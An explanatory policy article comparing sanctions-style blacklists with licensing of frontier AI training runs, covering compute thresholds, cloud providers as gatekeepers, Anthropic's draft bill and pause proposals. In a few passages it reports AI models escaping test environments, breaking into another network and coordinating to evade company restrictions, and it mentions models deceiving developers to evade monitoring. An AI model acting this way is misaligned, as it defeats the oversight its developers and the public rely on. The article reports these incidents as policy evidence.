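# Blacklist Screening Versus Default-Deny Licensing of Frontier AI Training Compute

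## How a blacklist and a licence decide who may train

Blacklist screening and default-deny licensing are opposite ways of controlling who may use a service. Under a blacklist, suppliers refuse the parties on a list and serve everyone else. Banks do this when they check customers against sanctions lists, which name people and companies that a government forbids them to deal with. Under default-deny licensing, suppliers serve only customers who hold a valid licence for the activity they want to carry out.

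In artificial intelligence (AI), the service at issue is compute, meaning the processing capacity of AI chips and the work done with it. Training the most capable models takes enormous amounts of compute, which many developers rent. Some proposals for governing AI would require compute providers to refuse any very large training run that lacks official approval. Such a rule works only if providers can refuse and there is a way to tell a very large training run from ordinary computing.

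### The size of a training run

During training, software works through a large dataset and adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, step by step. The arithmetic this takes is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications. FLOP measure the quantity of work, while FLOP per second measure a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled.

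A frontier training run is one large enough to produce a model among the most capable of its time. Lawmakers usually identify such runs by a threshold on training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked, set one at 10^26.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, give the formula that turns hardware into FLOP:

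training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. For language models it is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data to move through memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. The Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed close to 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers.

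At 40% utilisation, 10,000 such chips perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days.

Few developers would wait that long. Erben and colleagues put the usual length of a leading run at two to four months. A developer would need about 32,000 H100s to finish 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a run of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, on 16,384 H100s. At 40% utilisation, the formula gives 71 days for that run, which is within the usual range. On the 100,000 H100s that xAI had running in Memphis by July 2024, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 29 days, and newer chips are faster.

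An outsider can get two terms of the formula, the number of chips and the hours, from the customer's bill. The bill doesn't show utilisation or the number format, and 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles a chip's peak speed. For the 289-day case, utilisation between 20% and 60% gives a total between 5 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the run could fall on either side of a 10^26 threshold. The bill is still enough to calculate an upper limit. In 16-bit arithmetic, those chips could not have performed more than 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time.

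The developer can also calculate training compute as roughly six FLOP per parameter per token (a word or word fragment) of training data. The owner of the chips normally doesn't know enough about the model to do this.

There is also no agreed standard for which work counts as part of a training run. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, in which the model learns from its main dataset. The AI Act also counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. A legal threshold therefore needs to specify which compute counts, or people applying it in good faith could disagree about whether the same project exceeds it.

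### Why compute providers can act as a gate

A compute provider is a cloud company or data-centre operator that supplies the chips others use to train models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should use these companies as intermediaries, much as they use airlines, which must check passengers' identities and sometimes deny boarding.

The argument starts from the fact that, with the technology of 2024, large training runs needed thousands of chips in one place, plus power and cooling, and few companies could afford to build such facilities. Each provider typically serves several AI developers, so a government can reach many more firms by dealing with a handful of providers. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, also point out that a provider can cut off a renter at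 any moment, whereas nobody can recall a chip after export.

Providers also hold much of the evidence already. They record which hardware a customer ordered and for how many hours, in order to bill for it. Heim and colleagues judge these billing records very hard or impossible for a customer to falsify, while names, addresses and internet locations are easier to fake. Many providers also log power draw and the traffic between machines, and training has a recognisable pattern of thousands of chips running at a fairly constant rate with little communication to the outside. Providers generally can't see the customer's code and data, by design, so they can establish that 30,000 linked chips ran intensively for three months but not what the model learned.

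Several leading developers run their own data centres or have close partnerships with companies that do, which weakens a check that relies on the compute provider. Heim and colleagues would treat internal use as provision, so that a firm could not escape the rule by claiming not to be a customer. But the company that wants the training run would then be responsible for refusing it, whereas a bank has no comparable stake in a customer's payment. For self-supplied compute, an outside body would probably have to check the meters itself.

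### How a bank screens a customer

Suppose Alexey Kuznetsov, born in 1984, applies for an account at an American bank. The bank first collects his full name, date of birth, address and the number of an identity document. If the applicant were a company, the bank would also have to identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. "Know your customer" rules require these steps, and also require banks to assess each customer's risk, check riskier customers more closely and keep monitoring accounts after they open.

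Software then compares the data with the blacklists. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the main American one, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List. Exact matching would miss too much, since people use aliases and names can have missing parts or several spellings in the Latin alphabet. The software therefore scores how similar two names are and raises an alert when the score passes a level the bank has chosen. If the list contains an Aleksei Kuznetsov, born in 1961, the applicant will very likely set off an alert.

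The alert goes to a human reviewer, who compares the remaining details. Here the birth dates are 23 years apart, so the reviewer releases the account. If the dates and passport number had matched, the bank would have had to block the funds or reject the transaction, depending on the sanctions, and report the action to OFAC.

Whenever OFAC adds names, the bank checks its existing customers against the new entries, so a customer it cleared in March may lose access in April without having done anything new.

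A false positive is a party or job that a check stops, or holds for review, although the rule was not meant to stop it. Mr Kuznetsov is a false positive because he was briefly held, even though the reviewer let him through. A false negative is a party or job that gets through although the rule was meant to stop it, such as a listed arms dealer who opens an account through a shell company with a cousin's name on the papers.

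Egan and Heim would apply much of this routine to compute. When they wrote, US cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Providers would identify customers whose use exceeds a compute threshold, check them against the sanctions list and the Entity List, a US register of parties to whom exports need a licence, and report high-risk cases to the government. Because a customer can buy more capacity month by month, providers would also track each customer's total use and start the checks before it reached the threshold.

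### How a provider would check a licence

As Heim and colleagues describe it, a licensing rule would instead require the provider to withhold compute for training above a threshold until the developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained the necessary approval. The steps below sketch how such a check could work.

The provider first works out whether the chips and hours in an order could add up to a training run above the threshold. Most customers order far less than that and don't need to show a licence. A developer whose order could exceed the threshold has to show one, and the provider verifies four things.

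1. Authenticity. The provider looks the licence up in the register of the licensing authority, the body that grants and withdraws licences, or checks a digital signature. A document that was genuine last year may since have lost its force.
2. Scope. The licence has to cover this developer, this kind of training and, if the authority limits the place, this data centre.
3. Volume. The FLOP in the order have to fit within the amount on the licence, less whatever the developer has already used, including at other providers.
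4. Expiry. The licence has to remain valid until the run ends. A licence with 200 days left does not cover a 289-day run.

The provider refuses the job if any of these checks fails. Otherwise, it starts the job and keeps a running count of the compute used, because a run can use more than the customer ordered.

Volume looks like the hardest of the four to get right. A developer licensed for 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP might order 10,000 chips for 300 days. By the earlier arithmetic, that order comes to 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, which fits the licence, but 2.6 × 10^26 at peak speed, which is more than double the allowance. Whether the provider accepts the order depends on which figure the authority tells it to use. An authority that insists on peak speed will turn away developers who would have stayed within their licence, while one that accepts the developer's own estimate has to rely on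 the running count to catch an overrun.

Licensing also produces false positives and false negatives, but for different reasons. A provider might produce a false positive by refusing a licensed developer because the register is out of date, or by delaying a climate simulation that uses the same chips as AI training. A false negative occurs when the provider accepts a forged licence or mistakes a large training run for ordinary customer traffic.

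When a provider refuses a large run because a harmless developer has no licence, the refusal is not a false positive under this definition, because the rule is meant to stop every unlicensed run above the threshold. The refusal may still be damaging and even foolish, but the fault is then in the rule, and better checking would not fix it.

### Two changes at once

A business serves unknown customers by default under sanctions screening and refuses them by default under AI licensing. Sanctions lists also apply to persons, whereas a training licence covers an activity above a certain size. A bank must therefore turn away a listed person whether he wants to move fifty dollars or fifty million, but a developer without a training licence can still rent compute for anything below the threshold.

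The two changes are separable, and all four combinations exist somewhere.

| Object of the rule | Allow unless forbidden | Refuse unless licensed |
|---|---|---|
| A person | US sanctions list. An unknown party gets service once the bank has identified it and found no match. | US bank charters. An unknown firm may not take federally insured deposits until it has a charter. |
| An activity | EU AI Act, above 10^25 FLOP. An unknown developer may train, but must notify the European Commission. | US nuclear reactor licences. An unknown operator may not run a reactor, and a licence for one plant does not cover another. |

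Bank charters and reactor licences both permit an activity that is otherwise forbidden, but they differ in scope. A charter authorises an institution, which can then take any number of deposits without asking again. A reactor licence covers a particular plant up to a particular power level. A licence for a single training run would resemble the reactor licence. A licence to be a frontier developer would cover any number of runs, like the charter, and leave the provider with much less to verify.

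Objections to licensing can concern its object or its default. The objection that licences would burden every student and start-up concerns the object, and a high enough threshold answers most of it. Others object to the default because they think a state should not hold a veto over research before anyone has done harm, and this objection still applies to developers above any threshold. Egan and Heim's idea of denying above-threshold compute to firms on the Entity List, unless they have a licence, shows that a government can add a threshold without changing the default for unlisted firms.

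### Whether any country requires this today

As of early December 2026, no country is known to require compute providers to refuse unlicensed frontier training runs. This finding is most certain for the United States and the European Union. It is harder to rule out an unpublicised or very recent requirement elsewhere, such as in China.

The EU AI Act's compute rule puts duties on the developer. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is legally presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and its developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Act does not create a permit for training, so a cloud company that rents out the chips does not have to check for one first.

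American export controls come closer to regulating training through the compute provider, but whether they apply depends on the customer. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warns that supplying chips or support to train a model for a company headquartered in China may need a licence if the supplier knows the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule that extended licensing to chips for data centres that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China. Neither measure stops an American developer from training a model of any size.

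US domestic law does not require a licence to train AI models either. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The federal framework for testing frontier models is voluntary, and the White House had not published it as of September, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

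Three bills before Congress would give the government power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes one of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, as a full licensing regime, but the Act requires approval before release, after the training run has ended. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would apply earlier, letting a federal AI centre make developers keep within limits on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Since compute is such an input, the centre could presumably cap the size of a training run, though the duty to comply would still fall on the developer.

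## The case for allowing training unless a party is listed

People who want AI training to be allowed by default disagree about what safeguards to add. Some want compute providers to refuse service to parties named on a list. Others would rely on lawsuits after harm occurs, or let a court stop a particular dangerous model. They agree that developers should not need permission to begin training, and that a government that wants to stop a developer should have to give a reason specific to that developer or model.

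### Who has to prove what

Most organisations that rent AI chips mean no harm, and a blacklist lets them keep working while the government looks for the few that intend harm. To list a party, the government needs some evidence about it, which the party can dispute. Licensing makes the developer supply the evidence, and there may be little before a training run because the model does not exist yet.

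Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that if a model acquires a dangerous property, such as a strong tendency to deceive people, it will probably do so during training, when its abilities are hardest to measure. Researchers still disagree about which properties should cause alarm, and Ball and Ramakrishnan knew of no finding that models trained on more than 10^26 FLOP are particularly likely to be capable of catastrophe. An authority that demanded proof of safety before training would probably end up judging the applicant's procedures, since it could not judge the model.

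Both authors propose duties for large AI companies, identified by their annual spending on research or compute, rather than a blacklist, and they leave open how strict those duties should be. Uncertainty about an untrained model also affects the government as much as the developer. If nobody can tell whether a run is dangerous, whichever side has to prove its case will lose. Allowing training by default is then the better choice if people can repair the damage from a run that should not have gone ahead, and the worse one otherwise.

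### Restricting listed parties first

The proposal closest to a bank's blacklist came from Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and Janet Egan, then at Harvard, who had already proposed identity checks for large compute customers. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to the US Commerce Department giving their own views, addressed a gap in the export rules of the time, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American chips but not from renting them through the cloud.

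Heim and Egan proposed requiring providers to verify any customer using more than 10^26 FLOP and to refuse that much compute to parties on the Entity List. Other customers from the same countries would keep their access. They argued that banning whole countries would cost American cloud companies business, encourage China to develop its own capabilities and send customers to places with weaker rules. The government could extend the restrictions to unlisted parties once new models posed significant military or other security risks.

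Heim and Egan thought the United States could wait, partly because providers can cut off cloud customers at any stage. American laboratories were also likely to reach the next generation of models first, so American officials would see the dangers first. Few customers could come near the threshold. A training run of that size, such as the earlier example of 289 days on 10,000 H100s, takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $350 million at $5 per chip-hour. Heim and Egan counted fewer than a dozen organisations training at that scale.

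The plan needed a way to tell when to tighten controls. Providers would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and the Commerce Department would collect figures every six months on how much compute each region was renting, including in smaller orders. A sudden rise in small Chinese orders might mean that developers were splitting up large runs or moving minor work abroad to free their own chips for training.

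Part of this argument is now out of date. Heim and Egan relied on Executive Order 14110, since revoked, to make American developers report their safety test results to the federal government. The government did eventually tighten the rules for Chinese companies, but its rule on chips in data centres that serve them came in November 2026, almost three years after the comment.

The US government can restrict access to frontier models quickly without a system of training licences. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after discussions with the company, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026).

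The June order applied to finished models, though, and a training run is harder to stop in time. A provider can stop a 90-day run on day 40 if it has a reason by then. If the reason emerges on day 100, the customer may already have copied the trained model elsewhere, and cutting off access to the chips would not recover it.

### Old thresholds and small firms

The best-known recent objection to compute thresholds comes from David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and continued to chair the President's council of science and technology advisers after that. In October, he attacked a draft bill by Anthropic for treating models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He wrote in a post that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (reproduced in part in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

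Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, saying that leading models now take roughly 10^27 FLOP to train, about 100 times the proposed cutoff of 10^25 (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). The 100,000 H100s that xAI had in Memphis in 2024 could perform 10^25 FLOP in about three days. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released the same year, took four times the cutoff to train.

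Sacks also complains that rules impose fixed costs, which large laboratories absorb more easily than small ones. At the 2023 prices that Heim and Egan used, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $35 million and one of 10^27 about $3.5 billion. If getting a licence cost $5 million in lawyers, tests and paperwork regardless of the size of the run, it would add 14% to the cost of the smaller run and 0.14% to that of the larger one. Delay would probably also hurt a smaller firm more, since it has fewer other products to sell while it waits.

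Legislators can answer much of this by adding a test of company size. Anthropic (2026), in the policy framework behind its draft bill, proposed to cover only developers that pass 10^25 FLOP and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also exempts start-ups and smaller companies, as Anthropic noted when endorsing it. With both tests, a start-up with forty employees could train a model of 10^25 FLOP and remain outside the rules. As training gets cheaper, the financial test increasingly determines which developers are covered, and the rules closely resemble the company-based regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer.

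Sacks conceded that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". So his figures mostly support a higher threshold, and they aren't evidence for or against requiring a licence from a developer planning a run of 10^27 FLOP.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that any threshold based on training compute can miss capable models as well as catch ordinary ones. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. Such models gain much of their ability from extra computation when they answer a question, which a training-compute threshold does not count.

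A regulator could keep revising the threshold, but it would need expertise that governments tend to lack. Some of the choices are difficult. If a run crashes and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, does the lost work count toward the threshold? If a large, regulated model discovers a more efficient design, should the rules also cover a small model built on that design? Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions have too many possible answers, and that different states could pick different ones.

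Under a plain list of persons, the provider refuses a listed party however little compute it orders, so the difficulty does not arise. It remains in the version Heim and Egan proposed, because refusals there begin at 10^26 FLOP.

### Resilience in place of permission

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to licensing at any threshold. They argued against it in 2023 and kept to that view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They see licences to build powerful AI, like export controls, as attempts to limit how many people have the technology. Such limits, they argue, become harder to enforce as knowledge spreads and training gets cheaper. The limits can also make accidents worse, because if a handful of licensed companies supply everyone, a flaw in one model reaches many users at once.

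Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into resilience, meaning defences that work regardless of who built the model or what their motives are. Better software security, for example, also protects against human attackers. This is the most thorough argument for an open default, because resilience does not depend on the state knowing in advance which developers are dangerous.

The difficulty with relying on resilience is the time it takes to build. In its framework, Anthropic also calls for investment in resilience, including disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure, but warns that the most important of these measures take years to build. A government could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about the long term and still want limits on the largest training runs in the meantime.

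### Anthropic's draft bill

The draft bill that Sacks attacked applies an open default to models instead of parties. Anthropic had been circulating it among members of Congress when *Politico* published the text in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* quotes the company's spokesperson, who said the draft represented the proposals in the June framework.

Developers could release a model without asking anyone. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), to block a release the government would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

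Independent evaluators would examine the laboratories' models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and no other agency could suspend it in the meantime.

*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft bill's court process would make a dangerous model very hard to stop. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

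Other critics doubt the evidence that would reach the court. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the laboratory could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete to offer the cheapest, least bothersome audit. The Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and the draft would also override several state laws on frontier AI.

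陈 (2026) observes in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, a Chinese commentary on the draft, that no publicly disclosed AI accident would have met the test for blocking. A defender could take that as a sign that the test is working, since there has been no catastrophe. But the court procedure would not have been used so far either, so nobody would know whether it worked quickly enough in an emergency.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the general approach in a statement. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints and disputes it. Cimino wanted courts to act fast in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace dangers, but thought the power to halt a model was substantial enough to need protection against abuse. He accepted that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He said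 Anthropic would rewrite the part on state laws, and he thought it was probably time to revisit the risk thresholds.

Mowshowitz answers that workplace-safety law already lets the government get a temporary order without warning the employer. Some mistakes with frontier AI could be permanent, he argues, so the government should take the model down first and argue later. He thinks this happened with Fable 5 in June, but in an improvised way that damaged relations with allies and American technology's reputation for reliability. He would prefer a formal power to stop a model, subject to quick challenge in court.

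Mowshowitz's version would still let developers release models without a licence. He and Cimino disagree about whether a suspect model should stay available while the court decides. Legislators could adopt Mowshowitz's position on that and still allow release by default.

### The developer nobody would list

A blacklist works best against parties that have already done something suspicious. It gives a provider no reason to refuse a respected laboratory with a clean record, even if that laboratory is about to train a model it cannot control. Loss of control is one of the four risks in Anthropic's framework, and it can happen even if the developer has no bad motives. Someone with bad motives can also steal a careful developer's model.

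Defenders of the open default can point to three further tools for such cases: stop orders, liability and incident reports. A stop order, like the one in June or the one in the draft bill, applies to a model regardless of its developer's reputation. But somebody still has to notice the danger and persuade an official or a judge to act.

Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent accidents even if officials notice nothing, because the developer may have to pay for them. Sacks prefers this to an approval process. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down by themselves, and that product liability and market pressure already disciplined them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). From 9 December 2026, the European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software, so makers can owe damages for a defective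 product even if they were not careless.

Liability for damages is a good answer to ordinary harms, but it gets weaker as the harm grows, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. A $2 billion accident would ruin a developer worth $2 billion, and a $200 billion accident would ruin it no further, so the threat of damages gives it little extra reason to guard against the larger one. Developers may also disagree with the courts, or with each other, about how likely such an accident is.

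Incident reports can reveal some problems before anyone is hurt. Anthropic's framework would require large developers to report a serious incident within 15 days of discovering it. Serious incidents include the theft of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The government could respond by issuing a stop order or by listing the developer until it fixes the fault. In the 15 days before a report is due, however, the Memphis chips could perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than was used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

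These tools suit accidents that start small, where an early failure alerts the government and later developers learn from it. They would help little if the first serious accident were irreparable. Sacks does not seem to expect that. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said of fears that AI could harm people, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He may be right, but the open default relies on a well-meaning developer's own judgement to prevent that developer's first large mistake.

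## The case for refusing large training runs without a licence

Half a century ago, the designers of shared computers faced the same choice of defaults. Their rule for who may open each file could list either the people to keep out or the people to let in. Listing the people to let in became the standard advice, and the case for licensing AI training draws on much of the reasoning behind that advice.

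### Fail-safe defaults

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to refuse access unless a rule permits it. They credited Edward Glaser with suggesting it ten years earlier. They argued that the designers of a large system will not think carefully about every file, and that a file nobody considered is safer locked than open.

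They also thought mistakes would be easier to find. Suppose a company lets only named staff read its salary file, and someone leaves the payroll clerk off the list. The clerk can't work and rings the help desk the same morning. Now suppose the company lets everyone read the file except people on a list, and someone misspells the name of a dismissed employee. He keeps his access and has no reason to report the mistake, and nobody else notices it.

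Marcus Ranum, an early designer of firewalls, attacked the practice of listing forbidden things, which he called "enumerating badness", in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (Ranum, 2005). In a passage that Tech for Nonprofits (2005) reprinted, he compared the 75,000 or more viruses that a typical antivirus program could detect with the 30 or so legitimate programs on his own machine. It would be much simpler to allow the 30 and block everything else. Relying on a list of viruses also leaves a computer exposed to each new virus until it is added to the list.

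Ranum's comparison only partly fits AI training. Like his list of 30 programs, the list of organisations that can afford a frontier training run is short. Heim and Egan counted fewer than a dozen in 2023, and even a register several times as long would be easy to keep. But Ranum knew from using his programs that they were harmless. Nobody has used the model that the next training run will produce, so a licensing authority could still not know which applicants belong on its register.

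### When a mistaken refusal costs millions

If an error in the register stops a training run, the developer loses far more than a payroll clerk who can't open a file for a morning. A developer that has rented 32,000 H100s for a 90-day run pays $3.8 million a day for them at the 2023 price of $5 per chip-hour, even when they are idle.

When a wrongful refusal costs that much, the developer will complain at once, so the mistake should come to light even faster. But the complaints could distort the authority's decisions. Officials will hear from every developer they refuse, probably through lawyers and members of Congress, but nobody will complain when they grant a licence they should have refused. An authority that learns of its mistakes mainly through complaints is likely to become more lenient over the years, even if training has not become any safer.

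Refusing isn't always the safe way for a system to fail. When the power goes out, a lift's brakes engage because a fall is the worst outcome, but an electric door lock generally opens because trapping people inside is worse than letting in a thief.

Whether AI training is more like the lift or the door depends on how much damage a bad run could do, and how likely that is. Suppose that licensing delays each run on 32,000 chips by 30 days and the chips stand idle, which costs about $115 million. Suppose also that the review would catch every run that would otherwise end in disaster. Licensing is then worth its cost if

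probability of disaster per run × damage > $115 million

If a disaster does $1 billion of damage, the figure in Anthropic's draft bill, its probability has to be above 11.5%, or about one run in nine. If it does $1 trillion of damage, one run in 8,700 is enough. A review that caught only a tenth of the dangerous runs would raise the second threshold to one run in 870.

The $115 million estimate is rough. It is too high if the developer can use the chips for other work while it waits, and too low if the delay holds up a valuable product. Still, the result depends much more on the assumed damage than on the price of chips. On these numbers, licensing is not justified if AI accidents are expected to resemble ordinary industrial ones, but the risk of a trillion-dollar accident can justify it even at quite a low probability.

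Saltzer and Schroeder also considered a simpler alternative: reliably recording break-ins instead of preventing them all. An army that knows the enemy has seen its tactical plan can draw up a new one, so a record of the theft may be protection enough. Incident reporting for AI likewise depends on people still being able to respond once they know about the problem.

### Why supporters would license the activity

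Supporters of licensing think a sufficiently large training run is dangerous no matter who carries it out. Much of their recent evidence comes from the best-known laboratories. *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, describes an internal evaluation in July in which OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into another organisation's network without being instructed to. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Sanders's office, mentions similar admissions by Anthropic and Meta. It also describes more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover.

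Before July, a blacklist would have been very unlikely to include OpenAI. A licensing authority would probably have approved OpenAI too, so licensing might not have prevented the incidents. But they do show that a respected developer can lose control of its models and find out late. A licensing authority can at least set conditions before the run begins, such as how the developer isolates its tests and who monitors them.

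According to Senator Sanders's office, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all said at some point that they would halt or pause development if their technology got ahead of their safeguards, and none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. The companies would surely dispute the second claim. Each company currently decides for itself whether that condition has been met, while competing with the others. A licensing requirement would give the decision to a body that isn't competing with them.

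Some of the harm might also be permanent, because nobody can recall a model once copies of it have spread. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include a permanent loss of human control among the possible results of large training runs. If that happened, nobody would be able to write better rules afterwards.

Ball and Ramakrishnan objected that an authority cannot judge a model that does not exist yet. Al Ramiah and colleagues start from a similar difficulty but conclude that the limit should be on compute. They point out that aviation regulators can estimate risk from a long record of known failures, while AI regulators have nothing comparable. Tests for dangerous capabilities don't deal with failures that nobody has thought of. Regulators can measure compute before a model becomes capable, although Al Ramiah and colleagues admit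 that it is only an indirect sign of danger.

If nobody can tell a dangerous training run from a safe one, that is a better argument for a ceiling than for a licence. An authority would have no good basis for approving one developer and refusing another, so the consistent policy would be to stop everyone until the tests improve. Licensing makes sense if the authority can't predict what a model will do but can judge whether the developer would contain it if it turned out badly. This task is narrower and closer to what safety inspectors in other industries already do.

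### What the main proposals would refuse

Two international proposals and one American bill would stop large training runs by default. Al Ramiah and colleagues call their proposal a "Compute Pause Button". Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, published the other, a draft international agreement, in November 2025. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538), on 23 September 2026 (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes its contents.

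| Proposal | What it would stop | Who would stop it | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Training above a compute ceiling, for as long as the pause lasts | Governments, through rules on making, selling and using chips, and eventually the chips themselves | Cites 10^25 FLOP for a run and 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster as typical figures |
| MIRI researchers' draft agreement | All training above a ceiling, and smaller runs that the developer has not reported | The countries that join, led by the United States and China | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, advance reports from 10^22 |
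| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligent AI, permanently, and advanced AI development until a regulator is ready | A new federal department | Capabilities of the system, with no FLOP figure in the sponsors' summary |

Al Ramiah and colleagues cite two limits, a training total of 10^25 FLOP and a data-centre speed of 10^20 FLOP per second, which would not cover the same developers. About 100,000 H100s have a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP per second, and at 40% utilisation they reach 10^25 FLOP in three days. A cluster a tenth of that size reaches the same total in 29 days while staying well under the speed limit, so a government that monitored only the speed of data centres would miss it.

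The MIRI draft has a much lower ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, about a fortieth of the compute that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. At $5 per chip-hour, a run of that size costs about $3.5 million, which many start-ups could afford. The draft would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a registered facility open to monitoring. At 40% utilisation, sixteen H100s take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24, so their owner would be unlikely to break the ban by accident. Nobody could get a licence for an ordinary run above the ceiling, so the draft effectively bans those runs and applies a reporting rule to smaller ones.

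Both plans are international because a country can refuse only the training runs it has power over. If the United States stopped its own developers and China did not, the world might get the same dangerous model a year later from someone else, and the American delay would have achieved very little. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare their plan with the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, and say they do not assume the political will exists. Their plan describes what a pause would require if governments wanted one.

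The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban superintelligence in the United States and make a worldwide ban an aim of American foreign policy. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Their definition also covers a system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

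A compute provider could not apply that definition to an order for chips, because it cannot know what the finished model will be able to do, and the developer may not know either. To enforce the ban at the data centre, the new department would have to restate it in measurable terms, most obviously as a FLOP threshold.

The pause would end once a federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. If developers then had to pass a review before training a new model, the result would be close to default-deny licensing. The ban on superintelligence has no such end condition, and no developer could convince a regulator that its superintelligence was safe enough.

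The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2026), a Washington think tank, called a ban on AI advances "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Losing these benefits would do real harm, and for a person who dies waiting for a drug, that harm is irreversible too. Supporters of a pause can answer that existing models would remain available for research and that most of the benefits would only be delayed. That answer works for a delay of a year or two but not for the permanent ban, whose supporters have to argue that the risk outweighs whatever a superintelligence might have discovered.

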